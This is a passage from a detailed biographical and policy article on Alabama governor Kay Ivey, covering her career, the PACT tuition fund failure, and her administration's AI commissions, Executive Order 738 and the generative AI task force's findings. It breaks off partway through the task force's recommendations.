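# Kay Ivey: her career in Alabama government and how her administration took up AI

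## From Auburn University to lieutenant governor, 1963 to 2017

Kay Ivey, born in 1944, is a Republican who has been governor of Alabama since April 10, 2017. Her final term ends in January 2027. During her governorship, Alabama set up advisory bodies on artificial intelligence, set rules for its executive agencies on generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, code or other content), and passed laws on AI. Ivey ordered some of these measures and signed others that legislators had written. Before becoming governor, she spent nearly four decades in and around state government as a governor's aide, legislative clerk, higher education official, treasurer and presiding officer of the Senate. That work gave her long experience with the boards, budgets and bills through which Alabama later handled AI. It also included an expensive public failure in a college tuition fund whose board she chaired.

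### State offices and legal instruments

Alabama's treasurer takes in deposits, pays the state's bills and invests its money. The office also runs savings programs for the public. Voters elect the treasurer to a four-year term, with a limit of two terms in a row.

The lieutenant governor presides over the state Senate, appoints members to boards, and becomes governor if that office falls vacant. The Commercial Dispatch, a Mississippi newspaper, called the duties "largely ceremonial" when Ivey gave them up in 2017.

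State policy appears in several kinds of document, which differ in who issues them and whom they bind. An act is a bill that has passed both houses of the legislature and become law, usually with the governor's signature. It can spend money, create a permanent body or make something a crime. A joint resolution also passes both houses, but the legislature uses it to state a view or set up a study group, and it does not ordinarily add a standing rule to the state code.

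A governor issues an executive order alone, using existing powers to direct executive-branch agencies, and a later governor can rescind it. A governor's memorandum is a less formal written instruction to cabinet members and agency heads, and it depends on the governor's authority over them.

### From student government to the treasury

Ivey entered Auburn University in 1963. Auburn then expected women to join a separate women's student government. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's entry *Kay Ivey*, she joined the campus-wide association instead, sat in its senate, served all four years and was class vice president as a senior. Alabama Today's *Kay Ivey*, a list of facts from the week she became governor, makes the larger claim that she was the first woman elected vice president of the whole student body. She also organized students for Lurleen Wallace's campaign for governor. Ivey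 took part in a blackface skit at Auburn. When this came to light in 2019, she said she did not remember the skit and apologized. She graduated in 1967 with a degree in secondary education.

She taught high school in Sacramento, California, then returned to Alabama and joined Merchants National Bank in Mobile, where she worked with local schools on financial literacy. Vote Smart's *Kay Ivey's Biography* dates the bank job from 1970 to 1979 and gives her title as assistant vice president. She entered government in 1979, when Governor Fob James, then a Democrat, brought her into his cabinet as executive assistant for social services.

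Sources disagree about the order of Ivey's two jobs over the next six years. The Encyclopedia of Alabama places her at the Alabama Development Office, the state's industrial recruitment agency, directly after her job on James's staff, and then as reading clerk of the House of Representatives, the officer who reads bills aloud. Vote Smart reverses the order, listing her as clerk from 1980 to 1982 and assistant director of the Development Office from 1982 to 1985. *About Governor Ivey*, from the Office of the Governor of Alabama, also lists the clerkship first, but without dates. Iowa State University's Catt Center, which keeps an archive on women in politics, gives the same dates as Vote Smart, but the sources it cites do not include them, so the match is weak confirmation.

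The version with dates seems more likely, since it agrees with the official biography and leaves no gap before her next job. But James left office in January 1983, so most of her Development Office years would then fall under his successor, George Wallace. The Commercial Dispatch treats the post as part of her service to James. Vote Smart's list also omits the job on James's staff, which several other accounts describe.

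In 1982 Ivey ran for state auditor as a Democrat and lost to Jan Cook. From 1985 to 1998 she was director of government affairs and handled communications at the Alabama Commission on Higher Education, the state agency that coordinates public colleges.

Ivey changed parties in 2002, when she began her race for treasurer, according to Alabama Today's *Five things you need to know about Kay Ivey*. The same outlet's 2017 list describes her as a member of the Republican National Committee since 1989. Both can be true only if "member" means something looser than holding a seat on the committee, such as a donor's membership.

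Ballotpedia's *Kay Ivey* reports that she won the 2002 race for state treasurer with 50.8 percent of the vote to Democrat Stephen Black's 46.8 percent, a margin of about 51,000 votes. She was the first Republican to win the office since Reconstruction. In 2006 she won reelection over Steve Segrest with 60.5 percent.

### The failure of the tuition fund

When Ivey took over the treasury in January 2003, it already housed the Prepaid Affordable College Tuition program, or PACT, which had sold contracts since 1990. A parent or grandparent paid a fixed amount while a child was young, either at once or in installments, and the fund would later pay for four years at any Alabama public college. Martin (2009), in *State’s prepaid college program takes a hit*, reported that the standard contract covered 128 semester hours of tuition and eight semesters of fees. For a private or out-of-state college,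 the fund paid only the average price of Alabama's public universities.

The family had in effect passed the risk of rising tuition to the fund. Buyers were less clear about who backed the fund. Contracts from 1990 through 1994 promised full payment, but Martin explained that only the fund itself guaranteed it. Under the law as published by the Alabama Treasury, a PACT contract is not a debt of the state. Later contracts dropped the word "guarantee", but Jim Folsom Jr., who co-created PACT and was lieutenant governor by 2009, wrote that year that the program's marketing since 1996 had still implied a commitment to cover everything.

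To cover tuition, the fund's investments had to grow at least as fast as tuition did until the child finished college. PACT began with government securities and other fixed-income assets. The Greenville Advocate's *Broken PACT?* (2009) reported that the fund moved into stocks over the decade before 2009, and by April 2007 stocks made up 75 percent of the portfolio. *Issue Position*, an undated campaign paper by a candidate for treasurer, kept by Vote Smart, attributes the added risk to the managers' efforts to catch up after tuition began to outrun the fund's projections in 2002. Although this explanation comes from someone seeking the job, it fits the timing.

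When the market fell, PACT's assets dropped by about half while its obligations barely changed. According to the Clanton Advertiser's *PACT program freezes enrollment* (2009), the fund held $899 million on September 30, 2007, enough for 97 percent of its future obligations, which puts those obligations at about $927 million. On February 28, 2009, it held $431 million and needed another $481 million, so it owed about $912 million. Planned tuition payments of around $60 million a year accounted for some of the drop in assets, but most of it was investment loss. The fund was already slightly short of its obligations before the crash, even after years of rising stock prices.

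Ivey warned the 48,000 participants by letter at the end of February 2009. Her office asked families to leave their money in, because refunding everyone would have meant closing the program. On March 24 more than 200 parents and grandparents packed a board meeting. The board voted to keep paying tuition and to stop enrolling children, and it unanimously refused to shut PACT down and return what people had paid. Three members were to seek help from the legislature: Ivey, Folsom and Bradley Byrne, chancellor of the two-year colleges. House Speaker Seth Hammett pointed out that all three were considering a run for governor.

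Ivey's responsibility for this depends partly on who controlled the investments. The Clanton Advertiser identified her as chairman of the board and the official who oversaw the program, and the statute makes the treasurer the chair. The same law gives the whole board the power to invest and lets it delegate daily administration to the treasurer. Ivey ran the office that managed the fund and led the board that set its strategy, but she did not set the strategy alone, and the move into stocks had begun before she arrived.

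In April 2010, the legislature approved a rescue of the state's prepaid college tuition program. Education Week's *Ala. Moves to Save Program for Prepaid College Tuition* (2010) reported a package of nearly $548 million over 17 years, which the Senate passed 23 to 8 and the House 85 to 7. The appropriations did not begin until 2015 and ran through 2027, according to the Alabama Supreme Court's July 2012 ruling in *Perdue v. Green*. They came from the Education Trust Fund, the state's budget for schools and colleges. The act also limited tuition at some colleges, and some legislators complained that this squeezed the regional universities while exempting Auburn and the University of Alabama system. A new 15-member board took over that June. The statute now requires it to adopt investment guidelines with "failsafe measures" against extreme market swings.

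Even with the money, PACT would not pay all it had originally promised. Participants had filed a class action in January 2010, and the settlement a judge approved in July 2011 limited PACT's tuition payments to fall 2010 rates, so families had to cover any later increase. Young Boozer, Ivey's successor as treasurer, called the settlement the "best possible outcome" given the available assets, according to the Brewton Standard's *Settlement reached in PACT case* (2011).

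The state Supreme Court threw out the settlement in March 2012 because the rescue act had barred the board from breaking its contracts. Within a month, the legislature repealed that protection and made the repeal retroactive. The court let the settlement stand in *Perdue v. Green* in April 2013. Justice Shaw, concurring, called PACT "a cautionary tale" about government programs that take on matters usually left to families.

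Sherman (2025), in *Actuarial Report*, found that the fund had a surplus of $134.6 million in September 2025, with 3,622 contracts still active and all its money in bonds or cash. The actuary treated the state's payments as complete. From 2015, the board had raised tuition payments above the 2010 rates each year, until they exceeded what most colleges charged. The loss therefore fell hardest on families whose children were in college in the first years after the settlement, when payments were still frozen.

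Criticism of Ivey began as soon as the letter went out. The Franklin County Times' *Problems arise for the Alabama Prepaid Affordable College Tuition program* (2009) compared PACT, whose assets had fallen from nearly $900 million to about $484 million, with the Retirement Systems of Alabama, the pension fund for teachers and state employees, which had lost 23 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PACT if the pension figure measures only investment losses, because PACT's decline includes tuition it had paid out. A large difference would remain after any reasonable correction, and the obvious explanation is that PACT was heavily invested in stocks.

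Ivey answered that "only market conditions caused this, not staff or the board", a quote Alabama Today took from the news site AL.com. In September 2009 she told a business audience in Calera that a study by the Retirement Systems had found no mismanagement, according to the Shelby County Reporter's *PACT ‘going fine,’ state treasurer says* (2009). She also said that PACT could pay its students through August 2014 without help, and asked for a "temporary infusion of cash". By February 2010 about 5 percent of participants had withdrawn. WVAS's *State treasurer says prepaid college plan loses 5 percent* (2010) reported that Ivey said she was pleased the number was so low and took it as a sign that most families expected the legislature to act.

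One of her defenders, the talk-radio host Dale Jackson, wrote *Kay Ivey did not kill the PACT program* during her 2018 primary campaign. Jackson pointed out that the plan's design and the removal of the guarantee both predated her, but conceded one complaint, that she had kept encouraging families to buy in.

The fund's own numbers support Ivey's explanation of what set off the collapse, but she is less convincing on why a sharp fall in stocks could do so much harm. Nearly 12,000 of PACT's participants were already in college in early 2009, so a good part of its bills were due soon, and shares are a poor place for money that will be needed soon. The board chose to invest this way and could have reconsidered while Ivey chaired it. Her official biography says she worked to make the treasurer's office more open and efficient, and does not mention PACT.

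### The 2010 switch and the lieutenant governorship

Ivey announced her candidacy for governor in 2009, and PACT remained an issue during her campaign. With weak polls and fundraising, she switched to the race for lieutenant governor on March 31, 2010, about three weeks before the legislature passed the PACT rescue. Marty Connors, a former chairman of the state Republican Party, later dismissed the idea that party leaders had told her to switch, saying "you don't tell Kay anything". She won the three-way Republican primary with 56.6 percent of the vote.

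Her opponent in November was Folsom, the Democratic incumbent, who had served with her on the PACT board and on the same three-member committee. They spent part of the campaign blaming each other for PACT's troubles. Ivey faulted his leadership of the Senate. Folsom accused her of poor management and took credit for the rescue, which had passed while he presided over the Senate. Folsom had more money and more business support, but Ivey won with 51.5 percent of the vote.

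In 2014, Ivey became the first Republican to win re-election as Alabama's lieutenant governor. She beat Stan Cooke, the head of a religious nonprofit, in the primary and took 63 percent of the vote against the Democrat James Fields in the general election.

As lieutenant governor, Ivey mostly ran the Senate's sessions. The Commercial Dispatch described her as a moderator who gave no opinions on legislation, kept the procedure moving and cut off senators who talked too long. While she presided, the legislature passed House Bill 56, a severe immigration law, and the Alabama Accountability Act, which put public money toward private school places. Presiding over the votes does not mean she wrote or championed the bills, and the Encyclopedia of Alabama credits her with no particular part in drafting either one.

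Outside the chamber, she sat on the advisory committee for a $1 billion road and bridge program and held posts in national groups on military affairs and aerospace. As lieutenant governor, she succeeded Governor Robert Bentley when he resigned on April 10, 2017.

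## Governor of Alabama, 2017 to 2026

Robert Bentley resigned as governor on April 10, 2017, after the state Ethics Commission reported that he had broken ethics and campaign finance laws. The scandal had begun with rumors of an affair with a member of his staff. Ivey took the oath the same day and became Alabama's second woman governor, after Lurleen Wallace, for whom she had campaigned at Auburn. Her office says she had three hours to prepare, according to Newsroom America's *Ivey and Tuberville Pledge Smooth Alabama Transition on January 18* (2026). That can only refer to the final day, because the Encyclopedia of Alabama says she began preparing for a possible resignation in April 2016.

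One of Ivey's first decisions was to move a US Senate special election from November 2018 to December 2017. Jeff Sessions had left the seat to become US attorney general, and Bentley had appointed a political ally, Luther Strange, to fill it and put off the election. Republican voters chose Roy Moore, a former state chief justice, over Strange. Moore was then accused of improper conduct toward teenage girls when he was in his thirties, but Ivey supported him to keep the seat Republican. Doug Jones, a Democrat who would run to succeed Ivey nine years later, won the election.

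In the same months, she signed laws that shortened death row appeals, barred the removal of monuments more than 40 years old (including Confederate memorials), and let religious adoption agencies turn away gay couples.

### The 2018 and 2022 elections

Ivey beat four men in the 2018 Republican primary with 56 percent of the vote. In November she took 59 percent against Walt Maddox, the Democratic mayor of Tuscaloosa. Maddox wanted to expand Medicaid and start a state lottery. Ivey ran on job growth and on having restored trust in the government after Bentley, and she refused repeated calls to debate him. According to the governor's office, she was the first lieutenant governor of Alabama to inherit the governorship and then win a full term.

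Ivey faced more primary opponents in 2022, but she defeated all eight with the majority Alabama requires to avoid a runoff and then won the general election with 67 percent of the vote, according to Newsroom America's *Governor Ivey's Longtime Chief of Staff Liz Filmore to Depart December 1* (2026). Her Democratic opponent, Yolanda Flowers, was the first Black woman to win a major party's nomination for governor of Alabama.

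That spring, shortly before the primary, Ivey had signed three laws that conservatives wanted. The first ended the permit requirement for carrying a concealed pistol, over the objections of law enforcement groups, who said permits helped officers take guns from criminals. The second barred doctors from providing gender-affirming care to anyone under 19. The third regulated the use of school bathrooms and restricted what teachers could say about sexuality and gender identity from kindergarten through fifth grade. In *Governor Kay Ivey*, an op-ed written near the end of her term, Ivey (2026) recalled a television ad that shows the tone of the 2022 campaign: "Sometimes it's like the world's gone crazy. Thank God we live in Alabama!"

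### Taxes, abortion, health and diversity programs

Ivey raised the state gas tax in 2019 to pay for roads and bridges, as she had promised in her campaign. In March 2020 voters soundly rejected her plan to replace the elected State Board of Education with a commission that the governor would appoint.

Also in 2019, she signed the Human Life Protection Act, which makes performing an abortion a crime in most circumstances, with no exception for rape or incest. Even some national Republicans thought the law went too far. A court challenge delayed it until after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, a ruling Ivey publicly supported.

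Ivey kept Bentley's policy of not expanding Medicaid to more low-income adults under the federal Affordable Care Act. She cited the cost to the state, which would have to match part of the federal money. Critics pointed to rural hospitals that were closing under financial strain. Alabama remains among the minority of states that have not expanded the program.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the state health officer closed schools and beaches in March 2020, and Ivey issued a stay-at-home order in early April and loosened it at the end of the month. She added a mask requirement on July 15. UAH's *Alabama Governor issues statewide face covering order effective July 16* (2020) quoted its terms, which required masks within six feet of someone from another household, in indoor public spaces, on transport services and in outdoor gatherings of ten or more. She later urged Alabamians to get vaccinated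 but, like other Republican governors, refused to comply with President Biden's federal vaccine mandates.

In March 2024 Ivey signed Senate Bill 129, which restricts public money for diversity, equity and inclusion programs and limits how public institutions may teach a list of "divisive concepts". Institutions can fire employees who violate it. The NAACP and groups of educators argued that the law could discourage teaching about race and history, and the Encyclopedia of Alabama describes a "climate of fear" in schools, universities and libraries. That year's $9.3 billion education budget paid for teacher raises and for savings accounts that families can spend on private schooling. Ivey said the accounts gave families more choice, while critics said they took money from underfunded public schools.

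### The target of 500,000 skilled workers

Ivey's jobs policy began with an estimate that employers would need as many as 500,000 more high-skilled workers by 2025. The Alabama Workforce Council, a group of business leaders, gave her the estimate in a spring 2018 report, according to Made in Alabama's *Success Plus initiative aims to add 500,000 high-skill workers* (2018). Ivey adopted the figure as a state goal called Success Plus. "High-skilled" here means holding a credential beyond high school, such as a university degree or an electrician's certificate. In 2017, 43 percent of Alabama's workers had one, and reaching the target would have raised the share to about 60 percent.

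Yellowhammer News' *Report describes steep challenges for Alabama’s primary workforce development goal* covered an early projection that the state would fall about 200,000 workers short of its goal. By the midpoint, Alabama was only slightly behind pace, according to PARCA's *Success Plus Initiative*, which summarized a study that Ivey's office had commissioned.

The state narrowly missed the target. The Alabama Commission on Higher Education estimated in *Alabama's Success Plus Initiative* (2025) that 487,937 people earned a first credential from 2018 through 2025, or 97.6 percent of the 500,000 goal. The commission, where Ivey had worked before she became treasurer, blamed the pandemic for the gap. It cautioned that its figures for private colleges were estimates and that it had not done a comprehensive evaluation.

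A larger problem is that the count measures credentials earned, while the original goal was to add workers. A graduate who left Alabama or never took a job counts as much as a newly hired machinist. Many of these people would presumably have finished college without the initiative. The 97.6 percent figure is therefore a fair measure of the output of colleges and training programs, but it probably overstates the effect of Ivey's policy.

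Employment figures support the more cautious reading. Success Plus also aimed to raise the share of Alabamians working or looking for work above the national average. That share was 57.3 percent in both April 2018 and August 2025, according to Alabama Daily News' *Alabama nears 500,000 credential goal as Success Plus deadline passes quietly*. The official deadline, April 30, 2025, passed without an announcement. When the outlet asked about the result, Ivey said that she was proud of the progress and that the state would "keep pressing on" to raise participation. The Commission on Higher Education also found that after about age 30, the earnings of people with only a short-term credential level off slightly above those of high school graduates, and it recommended more emphasis on associate and bachelor's degrees.

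### The STEM Council

Ivey's councils on STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) had a separate origin from the 500,000 target and a narrower job, though some accounts attach the target to them. In 2017 she created the earliest of these bodies, an advisory council on computer science education, to widen access to courses and train teachers, and said she would use it "to help create new policies", according to the Alabama Governor's Office's *Governor Ivey Creates Computer Science Education Advisory Council*.

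A broader advisory council followed in 2018. According to Yellowhammer News' *‘Alabama’s Roadmap to STEM Success’ presented to Gov. Ivey*, its 78 members spent six months on a plan with 24 recommendations, on topics from basic numeracy to teacher training and career pathways. When Ivey received the plan, she said Alabama's students had "fallen behind in math and science proficiency". On the 2019 national tests, Alabama came last in the country in both fourth- and eighth-grade math.

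One of the recommendations was a permanent, independent council. Representative Terri Collins, a Republican, sponsored a bill to create it, and the House passed it unanimously in 2020 before the pandemic cut the session short. *Ivey creates Alabama STEM Council* (Beck) reported that Collins then worked with Ivey's office on an executive order that matched the bill. Ivey signed Executive Order 721 on September 21, 2020 (Gebhardt, 2020, *Governor Ivey appoints COSAM’s Mary Lou Ewald as a representative*). The council had 46 members and $200,000 for its first budget year. Its duties included judging the STEM programs the state already funded, which Collins compared to "quality control".

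The legislature later wrote the council into state law. It now operates within the Department of Workforce, which was formed from several agencies under 2024 laws that Ivey backed. In June 2026 Ivey named Collins chair and appointed new executive committee members from companies such as Airbus and Regions Bank, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Ivey names new members to STEM Council leadership* (2026).

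### The Innovation Commission and Innovate Alabama

Ivey created the Alabama Innovation Commission through Executive Order 720 in mid-2020, though sources differ on the month. Alabama NewsCenter's *Innovate Alabama sets focus on 2021 legislative session* (2021) gives June. The act that later built on the commission's work dates the order to July 16, and Ivey's office also gives July.

The commission was to study how Alabama could produce more startups and technology companies and what red tape got in their way, then present an agenda to the governor and the legislature. *Governor Ivey Announces Creation of the Alabama Innovation Commission* (Alabama Governor's Office, 2020) lists 15 members, most of them from business. Bill Poole, who ran the House education budget committee, chaired the commission, and Senator Greg Reed was vice chair. A six-member advisory council included Condoleezza Rice,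 the former US secretary of state, whose Hoover Institution at Stanford supplied research.

In its January 2021 interim report, the commission recommended an organization to coordinate and fund innovation, state money to match federal research grants, a branding campaign and a lighter rule for private venture funds. Within months the legislature had passed two bills based on the report, probably in part because the commission included budget writers and Senate leaders. Poole sponsored the bill that set up the Alabama Innovation Corporation, and Representative Jeremy Gray and Senator Rodger Smitherman sponsored the matching program, according to Made in Alabama's *New policies aim to spur growth in Alabama’s innovation economy* (2021).

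The corporation is a public body legally separate from the state. Under Alabama Legislature's *HB540* (2021), the governor automatically sits on its 11-member board and picks six of the other members. The board can make grants, invest and lend the corporation's credit to private companies. The act requires a broad reading of these powers, so omitting a power does not by itself forbid it. The commission issued its final report in December 2021, after 18 months of work, and left the corporation to carry out recommendations in five areas, including access to capital, commercial use of research and the digital divide. Poole, by then Ivey's finance director, became the corporation's first chairman, according to Alabama Governor's Office's *Governor Ivey Joins for Press Event as Alabama Innovation Commission Releases Recommendations* (2021).

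A further act, the Alabama Legislature's *HB247* (2023), let the corporation use the name Innovate Alabama and gave it a larger source of money. Innovate Alabama approves projects by nonprofits or local development bodies, such as programs that train and mentor new technology companies. Taxpayers who give cash to an approved project can subtract the gift from certain state taxes, up to half of what they owe. These tax credits may not exceed $25 million a year in total. At least $10 million of this must go to programs for small companies in low-income areas or owned by women or African Americans, a condition that seems inconsistent with the diversity law Ivey signed a year later.

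The matching grants are smaller. Innovate Alabama can match up to half of a company's federal small-business research award, to a maximum of $100,000 for a first-phase award and $250,000 for a second-phase award. The company must then keep its main place of business in Alabama for five years. The 2023 act also rules out any state guarantee of a company's debts. The old PACT contracts had left families confused about whether the state guaranteed them.

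Alabama also had separate bodies for AI. The first was a commission that the legislature created in 2019. A later one was the task force on generative AI that Ivey set up in February 2024 with Executive Order 738. Akin Gump's *Alabama Governor Ivey Signs Executive Order 738 to Create AI Task Force* (2024) summarizes the order.

### The end of the administration

Alabama limits governors to two consecutive terms, so Ivey could not run in 2026. The 21 months she served of Bentley's term did not count toward that limit. When she leaves office, she will have been governor for nine years and nine months, longer than anyone in the state's history except George Wallace, according to Everett (2026) in *‘The entire Ivey Administration is ready’*.

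Ivey is now the longest-serving woman governor in US history. She took the record in spring 2025, when she passed Jennifer Granholm of Michigan and Christine Gregoire of Washington, who had each served eight years. The Encyclopedia of Alabama dates the record too early, to her inauguration in January 2023, when she had served less than six years. Kim Reynolds of Iowa, who became governor six weeks after Ivey, is close behind.

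Ivey endorsed Tommy Tuberville, a Republican US senator and former football coach, to succeed her. On November 3, 2026, Tuberville beat Doug Jones by 872,561 votes to 806,253, or 51.8 percent to 47.9, in the unofficial count. It was the closest race for governor since 2002 (Lawson, *Tuberville won governor race with fewer votes, smaller margins than Ivey*, 2026). Jones, the last Democrat to win a statewide election in Alabama (Associated Press, *Republican Thomas Tuberville wins election for governor in Alabama*, 2026), was a much stronger opponent than Ivey had faced in 2022.

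The Republican margin for governor fell by 33.8 points from Ivey's 2022 victory. In Alabama Political Reporter's *2026 Alabama election results* (2026), the Republican margins for attorney general and secretary of state also fell, by about 26 points each. Most of the drop was therefore not specific to the governor's race, which makes it a poor measure of Ivey's personal appeal.

Ivey called Tuberville two days after the election and promised a smooth handover. Her chief of staff, Liz Filmore, who had overseen 23 agencies with more than 20,000 employees, was due to leave on December 1. Filmore's deputy, Nathan Lindsay, was to run the office for the rest of the term. Tuberville takes office on January 18, 2027.

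## Studying AI: advisory bodies and the generative AI task force, 2019 to March 2025

Alabama's first official study of AI began in the legislature. In May 2019 Senator Jabo Waggoner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Rules Committee, introduced a joint resolution to create the Alabama Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies (the 2019 AI Commission). Both houses adopted it unanimously within a week, and Ivey approved it, as Yellowhammer News' *Waggoner helping Alabama lead on artificial intelligence growth* (2019) reported.

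### The 2019 AI Commission

The Alabama Legislature's *SJR71* (2019) presented AI mainly as a source of jobs. It opens with 13 clauses giving reasons for the resolution, ten of which concern workers, employers or industry. Those ten cite more than 147,000 technology workers in Alabama, a direct impact of $13.4 billion from the sector, and a 57 percent rise in job postings for AI, drones, blockchain and other emerging technologies. None of these figures separates AI from the rest of the sector, so they do not show how many jobs AI had created.

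The resolution mentioned civil liberties in one clause, as a condition that AI not "compromise our American values, civil liberties, and freedoms". It did not name any particular liberty or propose protections for one. The commission was to study AI broadly, including in government, health care, education and transportation, and to consider whether the state needed a permanent AI commission.

Waggoner's public argument for the commission was also economic. He noted that Bloomberg had ranked Alabama 46th among the states for innovation. He paired the commission with a new law, which Ivey signed that June, offering incentives to out-of-state technology companies.

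SJR 71 provided for 18 members, and Ivey chose ten of them. She picked seven people from public universities and one each from a law firm, a health care company and a bank. The other seats went to the secretaries of commerce and information technology, four legislators and two appointees of the lieutenant governor. Ivey also named seven non-voting members, whom the resolution had not mentioned, including people from Microsoft, Southern Company and Alfa Insurance. Yellowhammer News' *Canfield elected chair of Alabama Commission on Artificial Intelligence, Waggoner vice-chair* lists all 25. The Commerce Department's account, Made in Alabama's *Secretary Canfield to chair Alabama panel studying impact of AI technologies*, puts the total at 24, which seems to be a miscount.

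At the first meeting, the members elected Greg Canfield, Ivey's secretary of commerce, as chair and Waggoner as vice chair. Canfield's department recruits companies to Alabama, so the choice suited the resolution's economic purpose. The members divided the work among five subcommittees:

- state regulation, oversight and possible legislation
- education and workforce development
- health care and medical services
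- future industries, economic development and research
- ethics, privacy and security

The commission's report to Ivey and the legislature was due by May 1, 2020, and SJR 71 required that it be published on the governor's website. The members were still writing it in late March. Anthony (2020), in *Auburn Engineering professors shaping future of AI in Alabama*, named the Auburn computer scientist Gerry Dozier as a lead author. Dozier's colleague Hari Narayanan expected the report to cover help for existing industries and startups, university research and worker training, as well as bias in business decisions, privacy violations and new security weaknesses.

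The commission appears not to have published a finished report, so its final advice is unknown. The pandemic had closed Alabama's schools that month and may have interrupted the commission's work.

### The 2021 AI Council

Waggoner returned in 2021 with a bill to create a permanent body, the Alabama Council on Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence (the 2021 AI Council). The Senate passed it 30 to 0 and the House 100 to 0, according to LegiScan's *AL SB78* (2021), and it became Act 2021-344.

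Under the act (Alabama Legislature, *SB78*, 2021), the governor appoints 14 of the council's 22 members, and the governor or a designee calls the first meeting. The council must meet at least twice a year and submit an annual report, which must appear on the websites of the governor, the legislature and the Commerce Department. The act took effect in spring 2022, a year after its approval.

No annual report seems to have appeared. Part of the reason may be that the act provided no money for staff and requires only a report "on any recommendations the council may have". In 2024 Ivey set up a new task force to advise her on generative AI. Her order did not mention the council, which already had the job of advising her on AI.

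### Executive Order 738

Older AI systems mostly sort things or make predictions, for example by flagging a suspicious tax return. Generative AI (GenAI) creates new content in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers train it on a very large set of examples, and the software repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. A large language model, which most chatbots use, learns which words are likely to follow others. It can therefore write fluent sentences that are false, an error known as hallucination.

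Ivey announced the task force on February 6, 2024, in her *2024 State of the State Address*. She brought up AI while discussing public safety, between passages on human trafficking and prisons, and told legislators she would not "preach like I know a lick about AI". She said new technologies could bring benefits but could be dangerous if people used them irresponsibly. The task force's report later printed a sentence about innovation and risk above a caption naming this speech, but the sentence comes from the preamble to Executive Order 738 and is not in the speech's prepared text.

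Ivey signed the order two days later. Her statement, in the Office of the Governor of Alabama's *Governor Ivey Issues Executive Order Creating Task Force to Promote Responsible Use*, was more enthusiastic than the speech. She called GenAI "a monumental step forward" in the government's potential to serve the public, but said the state must first study it carefully. Alabama had been only the third state to name an AI commission, by Anthony's count. By 2024, about 17 states had enacted a total of 29 bills regulating AI since 2019, according to a count cited in Government Technology's *Alabama Governor Creates Task Force for Responsible AI Adoption*.

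The text of the order, the Office of the Governor of Alabama's *Executive Order No. 738*, has six sections.

Ivey appointed the task force's chair and members and could remove them at will. Their job was to find out how executive-branch agencies already used generative AI, encourage responsible use and recommend policies. Agencies had to supply any information the task force requested. It would dissolve once it submitted its report.

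The task force's report, due by November 30, 2024, had to describe agencies' current use of GenAI and any risks, and propose guiding principles, training and a governance framework. The framework had to cover how agencies handle data, how they develop and test AI models and monitor them for bias and security weaknesses, and what role people play in controlling them. The order made human oversight a subject for the task force to study, but did not itself require an employee to check an AI system's output.

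By May 1, 2024, each agency had to list every instance of GenAI it was developing, using or buying, though the order did not define the term. Each entry had to include the name and vendor, general capabilities, purpose, and any steps taken to keep the use safe. A senior manager at each agency was responsible for the list.

The Office of Information Technology, which sets technology policy for the executive branch, had to set up "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where agencies could try generative AI without affecting live systems. Agencies remained responsible for their own data and paid for their own usage.

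Every agency had to consider small pilot projects using GenAI, but none had to run one. The pilots were meant to measure whether GenAI improved the public's access to services or helped state employees do their work. Agencies had to report the results to the secretary of information technology.

**Applicability.** The order covers every agency, board, office and commission in the executive branch, which leaves out the legislature and the courts.

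The order banned no product, and agencies could keep using GenAI while the task force worked.

### The task force at work

Ivey named 13 members to the task force, with Daniel Urquhart, the secretary of information technology, as chair. The six other cabinet members ran law enforcement, Medicaid, minority affairs, finance, labor and revenue. Bill Poole, the finance director, had earlier chaired Ivey's Innovation Commission. Two Republicans and two Democrats represented the legislature (Alabama Daily News, *Ivey creates new task force to research artificial intelligence, recommend regulation*). Narayanan, who had served on the 2019 AI Commission, and Matthew Hudnall of the University of Alabama represented higher education. Hudnall described the pilot projects as an opportunity for innovative businesses to test their ideas (Zupko, 2024, *Ivey's GenAI task force explained*).

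The full task force met four times between April and October 2024. Its four working groups, which also included technology staff from across the executive branch, held about twenty sessions on policy, workforce training, data management and ethical use.

Technology companies took part in the task force's work. Slides in the Alabama GenAI Task Force's *Task Force on Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2024) show that Microsoft gave the presentation at the first meeting, on April 3, and included its own Copilot assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams among its examples of GenAI. The task force's *State of Alabama Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Task Force* (2024) lists Deloitte, a consulting firm, on the agenda for July 24. The final report thanks companies with state contracts for contributing expertise to it. Ivey's order had called for outside experts, and these companies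 know the products well. They also had a commercial interest in how Alabama would buy and use AI, and none of the task force's 13 seats went to a consumer or civil liberties group that might have balanced that interest.

OIT and Microsoft also developed the framework for the sandboxes, which run on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Agencies may use only test data, may not connect a sandbox to live records, and get three test accounts each. These rules protect residents' information. However, a handful of employees working with test data can learn whether a tool functions, but not much about whether it improves public services. Ivey's order called for the pilots to measure such improvements, among other things. The final report gives no pilot results.

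### What the inventory found

The Alabama GenAI Task Force received inventory reports from 139 agencies. Of these, 104 reported no GenAI. The other 35, about 25 percent, named 108 different products from 72 vendors. These agencies used the products to write text, solve problems, generate code and translate, among other tasks. The safety steps they cited most often were education, security measures and continuous monitoring.

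The task force called this count "almost certainly" incomplete because vendors had begun adding GenAI to products the state already owned, in ways an ordinary user might not notice. An agency could accurately report that it had bought no GenAI, then receive some in a software update. OIT's general counsel, Laura Howell, had told the task force in July that there was "a lot of incidental AI usage in existing procurements", according to Alabama Daily News' *Alabama AI task force talks about the future*. Employees who used free chatbots without telling a manager would also have been easy to miss.

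The share of responding agencies that used GenAI was probably higher than the reported 25 percent, since some may not have known they used it or may not have reported it. The figure also doesn't measure how heavily an agency used a product, since one employee's translation tool counts the same as a system the whole staff relies on.

Ivey had also asked for a description of any risks from current uses. The task force's report lists privacy, misinformation, copyright, security, job losses and bias, but does not connect any of them to a particular product or agency. Its list of possible uses for generative AI includes predicting crime hotspots and disease outbreaks, although it classifies predictive analytics as traditional AI.

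### The ten recommendations

The task force recommended that Alabama:

1. adopt the NIST AI Risk Management Framework for GenAI systems;
2. govern agencies' use of GenAI through policies, without new state laws;
3. create a Technology Quality Assurance Board to oversee GenAI in the executive branch;
4. set purchasing guidelines that require vendors to disclose how their systems work;
5. train state employees, with mandatory instruction at the beginner level;
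6. use a checklist to confirm that data is accurate, secure and tested for bias before it goes into a GenAI model;
7. teach employees what can happen to data they enter into a GenAI system, and keep sensitive data out of model training unless the state controls it fully and has approved the use;
8. classify state data by sensitivity, with strict limits on high-risk data;
9. develop an accountability framework for GenAI;
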